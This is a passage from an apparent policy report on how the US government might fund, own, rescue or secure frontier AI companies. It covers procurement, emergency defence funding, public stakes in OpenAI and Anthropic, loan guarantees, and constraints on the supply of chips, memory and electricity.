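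Fixing prices for years, as in missile contracts, would suit AI badly. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, so a customer locked into the old prices would have overpaid. The Senate committee also warns against multi-year contracts for products with immature designs, because they leave less money for unforeseen needs. A minimum spending commitment, with prices and models open to change, would give the supplier some certainty without these drawbacks. But even that would be far less than the two decades of computing costs Anthropic has taken on.

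### The June 2026 directives and the missing money

President Trump signed two AI directives within four days in June 2026. The first, an executive order on 2 June, directed agencies across the government to adopt AI rapidly and strengthen their defences against cyberattack. The second, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, called for multiple vendors and directed the military and intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI. Lackey lists the memorandum's four themes as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

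Lackey supports the directives but argues that nobody has provided the money to carry them out. The Pentagon has a special budget category for software, but it is still a limited pilot. Military commands therefore buy most of their AI tools with money from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training, repairs and flying hours. The war with Iran had drained those accounts. In May 2026 the Pentagon put the cost of operations at $29 billion and acknowledged that the figure was incomplete. The navy was already cutting exercises and flight hours.

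On 24 June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funding, including $67.1 billion for defence. The request included $17.3 billion for operating costs and $21 billion to replace munitions, but no dedicated money for the AI software that the directives call for. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail about what it would buy. Lackey, whose employer Onebrief sells AI planning software to military commands, wants Congress to add a separate line for AI software. The article acknowledges that Onebrief would benefit.

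Lackey also raises the objection that emergency requests rarely earmark money so narrowly and that a separate line may not be necessary. The $17.3 billion would go into the accounts that commands use to buy software, so commanders could spend some of it on AI if they considered it more urgent than training or repairs. Use of GenAI.mil also kept growing into September without a dedicated line. That growth only partly supports the objection, because the portal is a shared service for the whole department, while Lackey is writing about specialised tools that each command has to pay for itself. Lackey's case for a separate line is convincing for those tools, but it doesn't show that the large AI developers are short of money. A separate software line would probably help firms like Onebrief more than it would help the large developers.

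### Where commercial incentives part from security needs

If customers and investors pay for frontier AI, their priorities will shape it more than the Pentagon's. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, compares four ways for AI companies to make money: selling to businesses, consumers or governments, or using their models internally. It predicts that businesses and governments will be more cautious buyers than consumers, which gives developers a reason to invest in safety and security. Consumers usually can't judge how safe a model is, and its misuse may harm other people. The paper explores possible markets using published research and dozens of confidential interviews, but it doesn't test its predictions.

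The two leading companies are already developing different sources of revenue. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. OpenAI sells to businesses too, but it told Forlini that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly", and advertisers have little reason to pay for better protection of model weights.

Governments are not always the cautious customers that CNAS expects. The Pentagon tests models for months before it allows them onto its networks, but it also pressed Anthropic to drop its usage limits and asked OpenAI for models that would seldom refuse a request. It was careful about secrecy and reliability but much less careful about misuse by its own staff. More military revenue would give companies a stronger incentive to protect secrets and make their models reliable, but it could weaken their incentive to keep other safeguards.

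Internal use is the hardest of the four markets for a government to influence, because no outside customer is there to ask for safeguards. Anthropic says in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress, as Rijo reports. Anthropic also warned that it could lose sight of some of its own operations as Claude writes more of its code and does more of its research. CNAS recommends requiring companies to tell the government about the most serious risks, including those from internal use. That requirement would work better here than the Pentagon's buying power, which only lets it set conditions on what it buys.

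CNAS also wants to use liability and insurance to make companies pay for the harm they cause. But Anthropic warns in its filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, so premiums could not fully reflect the worst risks.

A shortage of computing power could bring a company's commercial priorities into conflict with the military's, even when the company is willing to help. Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, and Anthropic was paying extra for capacity at short notice. When chips are short, a company that reserves them for a military project gives up commercial sales. A small contract gives it little reason to do that, particularly in a crisis, when the Pentagon may need far more computing power than it has ordered.

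## Government shareholdings, loans and rescues

Pentagon contracts are too small to keep a frontier AI company solvent. A government that wants more control over such a company, or wants to help finance its data centres, can buy shares in it, lend it money or guarantee its debts. American politicians and AI executives have suggested all three since 2025, often without saying which problem they wanted to solve.

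### Who pays, and what the state gets

| Instrument | Where the cash goes | Control the state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of new shares | From the state to the company | Votes, if the shares carry them |
| Donated shares | Nowhere | Votes, if the shares carry them |
| Special share with a veto | Nowhere | Power to block a few listed decisions |
| Direct loan | From the state to the company, which repays it with interest | Loan conditions, and often a claim on assets after a default |
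| Loan guarantee | From a private lender to the company; the state pays the lender after a default | Conditions attached to the guarantee |
| Price floor | From the state to the company whenever the market price is below an agreed level | Little beyond promises about output |
| Rescue | From the state to the company or its creditors once private money has run out | Whatever the state can negotiate, often a great deal |

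Shares that a government buys can carry the same rights as shares that a company donates, but the two affect the company's finances very differently. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion. If it donates 5 per cent of its shares to the state, the state gets shares worth $50 billion and the company gets no cash. The existing owners bear the cost, because they now own 95 per cent of the same business. If the state buys new shares instead, it has to pay about $52.6 billion for a 5 per cent stake, because its payment adds to the company's value. The company can spend that money on chips.

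A donated holding also produces little income for the public at first. If the company paid no dividends and the state sold 4 per cent of its holding each year, the sales would raise $2 billion in the first year, or roughly $15 for each of about 130 million American households.

A special share, often called a golden share, may have no financial value. US Steel gave the US government one to win approval for its merger with Nippon Steel. It lets the government veto plant shutdowns and certain other decisions (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). A similar share in an AI company could let the government block a sale to a foreign buyer, but it couldn't make engineers stay or keep the company's models competitive.

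Guarantees can look free because the state pays nothing unless the borrower defaults. Suppose the state guarantees $20 billion of loans for a data centre, the chance of default is 10 per cent, and lenders would lose 60 per cent of their money after a default:

Expected cost = 0.10 × 0.60 × $20 billion = $1.2 billion.

A fee of 6 per cent of the loan would cover the expected cost of $1.2 billion, although the state would actually pay either nothing or $12 billion. The guarantee can also create moral hazard, making a default more likely because lenders with nothing to lose have little reason to question the borrower's plans. If the chance of default rose to 20 per cent, the expected cost would double to $2.4 billion.

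Guaranteeing several companies doesn't necessarily spread the risk. Five guarantees of this size have an expected cost of $6 billion. If a single fall in demand for AI would ruin all five borrowers, the state has a one-in-ten chance of losing $60 billion at once.

### Lockheed, MP Materials and Intel

Lockheed nearly went bankrupt in 1971. It had lost heavily on military contracts, and then Rolls-Royce, which made the engines for Lockheed's new TriStar airliner, went into receivership. Congress authorised guarantees for up to $250 million of bank loans, by a margin of three votes in the House and one in the Senate. A board of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversaw the guarantees. Lockheed could not pay dividends on its common stock until it had repaid the guaranteed loans.

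Lockheed repaid the loans, the guarantee ended in 1977, and the government collected about $30 million in fees. Taxpayers did well, but that doesn't prove that national defence required the guarantee. Lockheed's immediate problem was a civilian airliner, which it stopped building in the 1980s after losing about $2.5 billion on it. A bankruptcy court might have kept the military production lines open. The guarantee also set a precedent, and at the end of the 1970s Congress approved $1.5 billion of loan guarantees for the carmaker Chrysler.

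The Pentagon's deal with MP Materials had a clearer military purpose. The company mines rare earths in California, and China dominates the processing of these metals into magnets for missiles and aircraft. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred shares, along with warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a set price. Together, the shares and warrants could give it about 15 per cent of the company. The Pentagon also promised a $150 million loan for processing equipment.

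The deal's most unusual term was a ten-year price floor. The Pentagon guaranteed MP Materials at least $110 per kilogram for its main magnet material, when the market price was about $60. At those prices, the Pentagon would owe $50 million for every 1,000 tonnes. In return, the company agreed to build a large magnet factory, and the Pentagon promised that buyers would take all the factory's output for ten years. Apple announced a $500 million deal with MP Materials within a week, which suggests that public support helped attract private customers. But the main test is whether the factory produces the magnets, and the company did not expect to start it up until 2028.

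AI models change more from year to year than rare earth oxide does, so a price floor for them would have the same drawbacks as other long-term fixed prices and would pay developers to keep selling old models.

In August 2025, the US government acquired about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in new shares for $8.9 billion, using subsidies it had already awarded to the company but not yet paid. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5 per cent if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business.

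President Trump later said that the stake had made the government about "$60 billion" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Even if his figure is right, a higher share price doesn't show that Intel can make the chips the armed forces need. The deal also removed project milestones from Intel's main subsidy agreement, so the government lost some of its power to make Intel build factories.

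The administration has since used the model elsewhere. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give $2.013 billion in grants to nine companies working on quantum computing, including IBM, in exchange for shares (Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*).

### OpenAI's backstop remark

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's computing. She meant a guarantee that would let OpenAI borrow more cheaply against chips that quickly lose value. She withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. The next day Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions.

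The remark still features in campaigns against public support for AI. *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, an appeal to voters by the political action committee The People United, cites it without mentioning the retraction. The appeal also points out that OpenAI had asked the White House for tax credits and loans. In an October 2025 letter, OpenAI requested that an existing tax credit for chip factories also cover AI data centres, and that manufacturers of electrical grid equipment receive loans and other help. Altman's statement also left room for guarantees to build American chip factories. The retraction therefore ruled out guarantees only for OpenAI's own data centres and left the company free to seek other public support.

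### Proposals for a public stake

In 2026 the debate moved from public money for AI companies to public ownership. In early June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a 50 per cent stake in developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 June Trump confirmed that officials were discussing stakes, and described a concept in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". He said he and Sanders were not far apart on some economic questions.

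The two plans differ greatly in scale. OpenAI's plan was to donate shares to an investment fund that might pay dividends to households. Officials had discussed it with Altman for more than a year. On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested a 5 per cent stake, then worth $42.6 billion. At the valuations Deutscher gives, half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would together have been worth about $909 billion. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reports that Altman also wanted other leading AI companies to contribute 5 per cent each.

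Altman's stated reason for the proposal is that a public stake is the best way to share the gains from AI, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman thinks AI companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Both motives could be present. Donating the stake would cost OpenAI no cash and would give Washington a financial reason to want the company to succeed.

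OpenAI's offer had not led to a deal by the autumn, and such a deal may need an act of Congress. In an interview on 28 September, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies, but when asked about taking shares in them he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

Anthropic has kept its distance from state ownership. In July, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that the company and the White House had not discussed one. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in September that the government and the public need "a stake", and Rupar (2026) quotes him linking this to Anthropic's support for regulation. Around the same time, he suggested joint governance of AI rather than control by the government alone (Bolt, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*).

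Anthropic then proposed its own fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026), committing 5 per cent of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. That stake would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking when it went public. The board may add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might donate to charities or pay particular groups, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI.

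The public would have no legal claim on that money, because the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Elon Musk urged Anthropic to give the shares directly to the public and pledged SpaceX stock to every American child. Anthropic did not say whether it would do the same, according to *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026).

### Sharing gains, securing supply and gaining control

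These proposals mostly aim to spread the gains from AI, and government shareholdings can do that reasonably well. The tax system already does some of this. The federal government takes 21 per cent of a company's taxable profits, whereas a 5 per cent shareholder would get 5 per cent of what remained, and only if the company paid it out. A shareholding adds most when a company's value rises long before it reports taxable profits, as has happened with the leading AI developers.

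A shareholding does not secure supply. Owning 5 per cent of OpenAI would not entitle the Pentagon to any computing time during a war. The Pentagon would need a contract that reserves capacity, perhaps with a loan or guarantee for a particular secure data centre. The MP Materials deal is a better guide than the Intel deal, because the Pentagon tied its support to a specific factory and arranged buyers for the output.

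An ordinary stake would not bring much control either. Porcaro (2026) explains in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the leading developers separate voting power from economic value. A nonprofit holds 26 per cent of OpenAI but appoints its entire board. At Anthropic, one special share lets a trust appoint most of the directors, and another gives 50.1 per cent of the votes to a company set up for the founders. Neither share has any claim on Anthropic's economic value. A state with 5 per cent of the ordinary shares could share in the profits but be outvoted every time.

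A government that wants a say in a few decisions, such as a sale to a foreign buyer or the withdrawal of a military service, could ask for a special share limited to those decisions. This would cost the public nothing upfront and be easier to justify than a large shareholding. The company would probably want something in return. US Steel, for example, needed approval for its merger. Taking control against the owners' wishes would require legal powers, which are covered in "Legal powers to direct or take over an AI company".

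### The state as owner and regulator

Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes that a government stake would create regulatory conflicts. If a new safety rule cut the value of a $1 trillion company by 10 per cent, a government with 5 per cent of the shares would lose $5 billion. The rule might still be worth having, but officials who had promised the public a dividend would find it harder to defend.

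The conflict also affects procurement. The Pentagon is supposed to choose the model that works best for each mission, but if the government owned shares in one AI company, a rival in which it owned none would have reason to doubt that it had a fair chance. A government could also use its regulatory power to obtain shares. The Commerce Department, which already acquires company shares on the government's behalf, imposed export controls on one of Anthropic's models in 2026 and lifted them the day before the news of OpenAI's offer. Nothing suggests that the two events were connected, but companies would have trouble ignoring the possibility if the same officials were asking them for shares.

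Supporters of public ownership can reasonably reply that governments already gain, through taxes, when the companies they regulate succeed. An independent fund with non-voting shares would keep officials out of management decisions. Equal stakes in every leading company, as Altman suggested, would remove the temptation to favour one.

Equal stakes wouldn't protect companies outside the scheme, though. A government that owned 5 per cent of each established developer would profit less if a newcomer undercut them, or if anyone could run an open-weight model for free. The Pentagon needs those alternatives in case a main supplier drops out. An independent fund would reduce this problem, but political pressure would remain as long as voters received money from it.

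### Too big to fail

A company is too big to fail when lenders expect the state to rescue it, whatever the state has promised. They therefore charge it less interest, and it borrows more. Its collapse would then do more damage, which makes a rescue more likely.

Some Democrats want to rule out a rescue in advance. Casar (2026), a Texas congressman, drafted a House resolution against giving money or "exceptional regulatory support" to companies and financial institutions facing insolvency because of AI. He unveiled it with Maxine Waters on 28 October. Under the resolution, failing companies would go into bankruptcy, and support would go to Americans harmed by a crash instead. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) points out that the resolution is nonbinding. The Revolving Door Project (2026) goes further in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility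 of AI Bailout*, asking Democrats to reject public funds for the industry under any circumstances.

Casar's case rests on the size of the whole sector. The resolution's preamble puts the debt of AI-related firms in the trillions of dollars, much of it raised in private credit markets that disclose little. It also mentions one AI firm, presumably the chipmaker NVIDIA, with a market value of about 16 per cent of gross domestic product. These figures support the fear of a financial crisis, but they don't show that the armed forces would lose an essential service. A crash could ruin lenders and data centre builders while the models kept running, and a military supplier could fail without doing much harm to the economy.

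Public money might reach investors even if Congress refused to help AI companies. *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) describes one way this could happen. Private credit companies own many AI-related assets, and many of their parent firms own life insurers that hold risky loans. If an insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders, usually up to a limit. These funds do not protect AI developers, but lenders may take larger risks if they can pass bad loans to an insurer whose customers have this protection.

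Other critics use "bailout" more loosely. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, apply it to a bill they believe contains many giveaways to the AI sector. Easier permits may be a subsidy, and a poor one, but they wouldn't pay off an insolvent company's creditors. Calling every form of help a bailout makes it harder to see which forms would encourage reckless borrowing.

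After Friar's remark, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks made the simplest argument against a rescue. He wrote that there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major frontier model companies and others would replace any that failed. This argument is convincing if one company fails because of its own mistakes, but much weaker if investors abandon all five at once. Sacks later wrote that the country "can't afford to go backwards" on AI investment, which The People United took as a sign that a rescue was possible.

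Lenders also have reason to doubt a promise never to rescue any company. A later Congress can break it, and a president facing a recession or a war would be under pressure to do so. The promise is easier to believe if the government can let a company fail without losing the service it needs.

### What should survive an insolvency

The armed forces need a working model, people who can maintain it and machines to run it on. A government can preserve these without protecting the company's shareholders from losses or ensuring that its lenders are repaid in full. Britain took this approach with Rolls-Royce, Lockheed's engine supplier. It let the old company fail, bought the aero-engine business from the receiver and kept the engines in production under state ownership.

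American bankruptcy law already allows something similar. Under Chapter 11, a company can keep operating while a court holds off its creditors, and it can sell parts of the business. It can also drop contracts that lose money, which might include a small military contract with costly security rules.

The law generally lets customers who license intellectual property keep using it after the developer abandons the contract, as long as they keep paying, but they can't force the developer to update it. This right is useful to a military that has the model on its own computers, but once the developer stops paying for the cloud machines, it is of little value to a military that relies on them.

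A failing AI company's model weights are the easiest part of it to save, but they are also easy to lose. A court will usually favour the highest bidder, so the government would need to be ready to block a sale to a hostile buyer. Copies of the weights also need guarding while the company cuts staff. An escrow agreement signed in advance would reduce the risk of losing access.

Staff are harder to keep, because engineers can leave as soon as they doubt the company's future and competitors would hire many of them. A government could pay bonuses to the small group that maintains the military version for staying until another supplier takes over. This would be far cheaper than keeping the whole workforce, though it would not produce new models.

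Keeping an AI company's service to the military running should cost far less than rescuing the whole company. In early 2026, Anthropic valued its existing and expected Pentagon contracts at more than $150 million a year, or about $75 million for six months. Six months of the whole company's expenses, at its third-quarter rate, would be $35 billion. Running the Pentagon work alone would cost more than the contract price, because the rest of the company shares the cost of security, software and computing. Even at ten times that price, six months would cost about $750 million.

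A government could arrange most of a rescue before an AI developer fails. Its contracts could require a continuity plan that names the staff, machines and software a military AI service depends on. If the developer failed, the government could lend it enough to keep that service running for a few months while officials moved the work to another model. The government would have a claim to repayment ahead of older debts. The loan would not protect shareholders, so it would create little moral hazard.

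This plan would fail if several developers collapsed at the same time and no solvent company could take over. The government might then have to rescue a whole company or buy one. The terms of Lockheed's 1971 rescue would be a reasonable starting point, with a cap on the guarantee, fees, outside supervision and no dividends. Chrysler's later rescue added warrants, which the government sold for $311 million after the carmaker recovered.

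## Securing chips, electricity and data centres

A frontier AI company can have billions of dollars and still be unable to buy enough computing power. Its models run on chips from a handful of factories, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, and the data centres that house the chips can use as much electricity as a large city. A government that relies on the company also depends on those factories and power lines.

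### From raw material to running model

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly. One factory prints the processor's circuits on silicon wafers, another makes the memory, and a packaging plant joins the two. Manufacturers then build the chips into servers, which need a data centre and electricity to run a model.

| Input | Main suppliers | Main limit in 2026 |
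|---|---|---|
| Critical minerals | China, especially for gallium and rare earths | Export controls, partly suspended until January 2027 |
| Chipmaking tools | ASML, for the most advanced lithography machines | Dependence on one company |
| Advanced processors | TSMC | Factory space |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all output already sold |
| Packaging | TSMC; Amkor, ASE and Intel as alternatives | Easing |
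| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta and other assemblers | Scarce, expensive ordinary memory |
| Electricity | Utilities; makers of turbines and transformers | Waits of several years |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other large operators | Late power connections and construction |

China has the strongest hold on minerals. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, while the United States has produced none since 1987 (Schnebele, *Gallium*, US Geological Survey summary, 2026). AI processors use silicon, but lasers, telecommunications equipment and military electronics need gallium compounds, which often have no effective substitute. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. It has extended the suspension by only two months, to 27 January 2027, and a separate ban on sales to American military users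 remains in force (*China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, in the state newspaper Global Times, 2026). A pause in newer controls on rare earths also ends in January (*China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, AsiaOne, 2026).

The ban did less damage than many people feared. Kumar (2026) argues in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* that the United States coped well by turning to Japanese, German and Canadian suppliers. Import figures support this. American gallium imports rose from 11,000 kilograms in 2024 to an estimated 25,000 in 2025, although the ban applied for most of that year. But Germany stopped primary production in 2016, Japan produces only about 3,000 kilograms a year, and Schnebele records no primary production in Canada, so much of the gallium from these countries was probably recycled or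 originally Chinese.

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC uses them in Taiwan to make nearly all the leading AI processors. In 2026 the main chip designers are all moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. In March, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimated that AI would take just under 60 per cent of the process's output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. It forecast that TSMC would fall short of demand for two years, because the company has to build more cleanrooms before it can install more machines.

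Memory is now the scarcest component. Three companies control 95 per cent of global supply, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. The research group Epoch AI found that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the ASML machines. SK Hynix warned in October that the shortage could last until 2030, and it has committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term agreements (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). High-bandwidth memory also needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, so making more of it worsens the shortage of ordinary memory, which AI servers also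 use.

Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Gigacycle* argues that energy has replaced chips as the main constraint. The trade publication Manufacturing Dive reports that projects totalling more than 2,100 gigawatts are waiting for grid connections, which take three to seven years. Developers abandon many such projects, so the queue overstates what they will build. The same article cites a projection that 30 to 50 per cent of the data centre capacity planned for 2026 will slip to 2028. Developers can avoid the queue by using gas turbines, but Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* describes the turbines as sold out.

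A shortage of either chips or electricity can delay a data centre. A company may still be waiting for memory when its building is finished, or for a transformer when its chips are already on order. Energy shortages also affect chip factories. In March 2026, missile and drone strikes on Qatar's Ras Laffan gas hub cut off a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas supply, and electricity costs rose sharply for chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea.

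### How computing differs from munitions

Military and commercial users need much the same chips. In a crisis, a cloud company can pause some customers' jobs, load a model the military has approved and give the military the machines within hours. The chips still work after the crisis. Missiles can be used only once, and the factories that make them have few civilian customers, so the armed forces prepare for war by storing missiles and paying for spare production lines.

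The amount of computing needed may also be small compared with the commercial supply. If the Pentagon wanted an extra 100 megawatts during a crisis, that would be less than 6 per cent of the 1.8-gigawatt data centre campus that the Department of Energy plans at Paducah, Kentucky. During the Second World War, by comparison, the United States had to convert about 90 per cent of its manufacturing to war production, according to the Hamiltonian Journal essay.

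Computing is much harder to store, though. An hour of unused computing is lost, and a chip in a warehouse loses value as better ones arrive. A new chip factory takes at least two years to build and equip (CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*), but existing factories can change what they make sooner. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving a quarter of TSMC's 3-nanometre smartphone production to AI would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's newest processors, but only if there were enough memory and packaging for them.

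In a short crisis, a government mainly needs the right to use existing computers. In a long war, or after an attack on Taiwan, it would also need chip factories outside Taiwan, which it would have to start building years in advance.

### What a military user needs in a crisis

Without reserved capacity, the military would have to compete for computing power just when other buyers might want more. CSIS warns that governments, universities and small companies are less able than the largest technology firms to absorb rising prices. The largest firms can also sign multi-year contracts that secure future supply.

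Reserving machines and leaving them idle is expensive. Suppose the Pentagon wanted 10,000 chips on call at a price of $2.50 per chip per hour, with all the figures here illustrative:

10,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.50 = $219 million a year.

The cloud company could instead rent the chips to customers who accept interruption, at 70 per cent of the normal price. The Pentagon would then cover only the remaining 30 per cent, or about $66 million a year, and pay the full price for any hours it used. This would work well for jobs that can stop and restart, such as training a model, but badly for a service that hospitals use around the clock.

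Some computing capacity for classified work has to be ready before a crisis, even if it is partly idle, because officials can't approve a building, a network and its staff within hours. The Army is trying to obtain such capacity in exchange for land. *以土地换算力* ("trading land for computing power"), a Chinese article by 李 that draws on the Financial Times, reports that the Army conditionally chose two developers in March 2026. The investment firm Carlyle would build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data centre company CyrusOne on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The developers would pay the full cost, about $2 billion per project, and the Army would receive computing power instead of rent. The plan was to open the Fort Bliss site in fiscal 2027 and the Dugway site in fiscal 2029.

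Data centres also have to withstand attack. *The Invisible Backbone*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. The group considers the equipment around data centres an easier target in the United States. Many of the substations and large transformers that supply data centres have little protection, and destroying one could stop a site for months. Most AI data centres have backup power for only a short time, and generators don't help if an attacker cuts the fibre-optic cables, which often run beside power lines and roads.

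A site on a military base is easier to guard, but also a more obvious target. The Army's latest offer of land requires developers to keep the base powered for 14 days if the public grid fails (Udinmwen, 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*). Fortune reported in October that the Pentagon had ordered bases to plan for 90 days without the grid, so the developers would cover less than a sixth of that period. Spreading the work across several sites far from each other would protect it better than strengthening one site, provided each already had the approved model and data.

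### What each policy has delivered

Chip factories have received the most public money. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for manufacturing. Intel's award later became the government's shareholding in that company. The Commerce Department awarded Micron more than $6 billion for two factories in Idaho and one in New York. Micron, the only American company among the three big memory makers, still produces less than 2 per cent of its memory in the United States. CSIS expects the Idaho factories to open in 2027 at the earliest and says Micron's goal is to raise that share to 10 per cent over the next decade.

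Offers of federal land have attracted large projects quickly, but the buildings will take years. The Department of Energy listed 16 possible sites in 2025. At Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant, it chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop the campus and the power company NextEra to supply it, with more than $100 billion of private money. The project is due to be completed in 2031, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) describes a similar project at Portsmouth, Ohio. At Savannah River, a former nuclear weapons site in South Carolina, the contractor Amentum is negotiating a lease for a data centre with 2 gigawatts of its own generation, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah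 River AI project* (2026). But the department has not taken up the proposals it invited for its Tennessee site, according to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

These projects don't automatically give the armed forces any computing power. The Paducah announcement mentions none reserved for the government. In November 2026 the Army offered 25-year leases at nine more bases, with proposals due by 18 January 2027. It prefers a power plant with a data centre, will consider a power plant alone and will reject a data centre alone (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). In return, the Army wants energy resilience, according to Federal News Network's *Army offers its land to private companies for power plants, data centers* (2026). That would help a base through a blackout, but unlike the Fort Bliss arrangement, it wouldn't secure computing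 for military AI.

Faster permits help where paperwork is the main cause of delay, but they don't shorten the wait for transformers or turbines. They could save a lot of time on high-voltage lines, which can take a decade to approve and build. Building on federal land avoids some local obstacles, but Kentucky's utility regulator still has to approve the power contract for Paducah, and the Army Corps of Engineers has to review the environmental effects of projects on bases.

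Agreements with allies matter because so much of the supply chain will stay abroad. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend more than $500 billion on new factories in South Korea, far more than Washington is offering at home. European governments have their own computing plans ("How Britain, Europe and China support their AI suppliers"). For minerals, the United States launched the Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement in early 2026 (Widman's *US continues strengthening domestic supply chains to reduce reliance on foreign sources* (2026)). Companies have announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, but these can't replace Chinese supply until they produce metal. Meanwhile, the number of minerals for which the United States imports more than half of what it uses rose from 46 in 2024 to 54 in 2025, despite more than $1 billion of federal investment in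 domestic production (The Deep Dive's *US Grew More Reliant on Mineral Imports in 2025, Reversing Two-Year Decline* (2026)).

A mineral stockpile would be remarkably cheap. The United States used about 19,000 kilograms of gallium in 2025, at an average import price of $580 per kilogram:

19,000 × $580 ≈ $11 million for a full year's supply.

The gallium would cost less than the $29.9 million the Pentagon awarded in November 2025 for a demonstration plant to recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste. However, large government purchases would raise the price, and the country would still need factories to turn the metal into wafers. The US Geological Survey (USGS) has no figure for a government gallium stockpile. For germanium, another metal that China has restricted, USGS's *Germanium* (2026) shows that the government planned possible sales from its stockpile in fiscal 2025 but no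 purchases.

Reserved computing has delivered the least so far, although it would help fastest in a crisis. The land deals at Fort Bliss and Dugway are the clearest attempt to secure it. The president could also use the Defense Production Act to order companies to put military work first ("Legal powers to direct or take over an AI company"), but a contract signed in peacetime would let both sides test the handover.

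### Whether to designate AI as critical infrastructure

American law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy or public health. The president decides which sectors qualify. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has proposed four tests for that decision: the assets must form a coherent sector, their disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must leave a gap, and coordination with government must bring a real benefit.

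ARI argues that AI passes all four tests. Hospitals, banks and the armed forces build on models from a few companies, so one compromised model could cause failures in many places at once. Designation would give the sector a lead federal agency, a place in national risk planning and a channel for threat intelligence. Companies would also have to report serious cyber incidents.

The best argument against designating AI as its own sector is the precedent of space systems and the bioeconomy, which President Biden declined to add when he renewed the list of sectors in 2024. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made little sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough. AI likewise relies on the energy, communications and information technology sectors, which are already designated. ARI replies that space had established regulators,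 whereas no agency has comparable authority over AI, and that AI faces unusual threats such as the theft of model weights and the poisoning of training data.

ARI makes a good case for a lead agency, but its evidence suggests that designation would do little to protect the physical supply. The weak points it describes are mostly substations, transformers and cables, which remain poorly protected even though their sectors have been designated for years. Its proposed AI sector is also very broad, covering chip factories, data centres, model developers and delivery platforms. A government could start with a short list of the sites and companies that essential services rely on, as ARI recommends doing within a designated sector. Those sites could then get priority for spare transformers and have their backup power tested regularly.

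### Electricity bills, local opposition and subsidies

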